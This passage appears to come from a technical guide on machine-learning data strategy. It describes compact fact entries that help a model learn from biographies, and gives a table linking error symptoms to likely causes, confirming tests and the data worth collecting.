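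- *Writing them more compactly.* In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation. When these entries amounted to 30% of the original biographies' length, an existing model that they trained further learned 20 times as many facts.

Buying biographies of more people would have made the problem worse, because each fact would have been a smaller share of the text.

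### From symptom to purchase

The table below starts from symptoms a team can observe. Most have several possible causes, so the team should run the test in the third column before buying any data. Poor optimisation can look like several of these problems, so the team should first rule it out by retuning the model and training it for longer.

| Symptom | Likely term | Confirming test | What to collect |
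|---|---|---|---|
| Test error still falls as the sample grows | Estimation error | Retrain on subsets with a fixed procedure and forecast the next purchase | More of the same, in rounds |
| Training and test error level off together, well above the estimated Bayes risk | Approximation error | Train a richer model on the same data | Nothing until the new model's learning curve is known |
| Very different models level off at the same error | Bayes risk, or a weakness the models share | Label some inputs repeatedly, and try a new variable on a pilot sample | The new variable, for training and deployment |
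| Error is low on the training source but high in deployment | Mismatch | Label a random deployment sample, and check whether a classifier can tell the two sources apart | Examples from the deployment regions that training missed |
| Deployment includes cases that fit none of the labels | Missing class | Have experts label a random deployment sample | Examples of the class, and an output for it |
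| Experts find a condition recorded under other labels | Bayes risk from a hidden class | Establish the true label for some cases, and test candidate measurements on them | The measurement that separates the class, with corrected labels |
| One group's error stays high | Any term, within that group | Plot the group's own learning curve, then try a richer model and new variables | The group's examples if its curve falls, new variables if only they help |
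| Adding a source raises the error on the team's own cases | Mismatch, often combined with approximation error | Compare models with and without the source, then repeat with a richer class | More similar sources, or more of the team's own cases |
| More examples per site bring no gain, and new sites do badly | Too few sites | Hold out whole sites and plot error against the number of sites | A moderate number of examples from many new sites |
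| A language model learns nothing from a small specialised dataset | Approximation error from limited capacity | Train a larger model, or raise the dataset's share | Compact versions of the most important facts |
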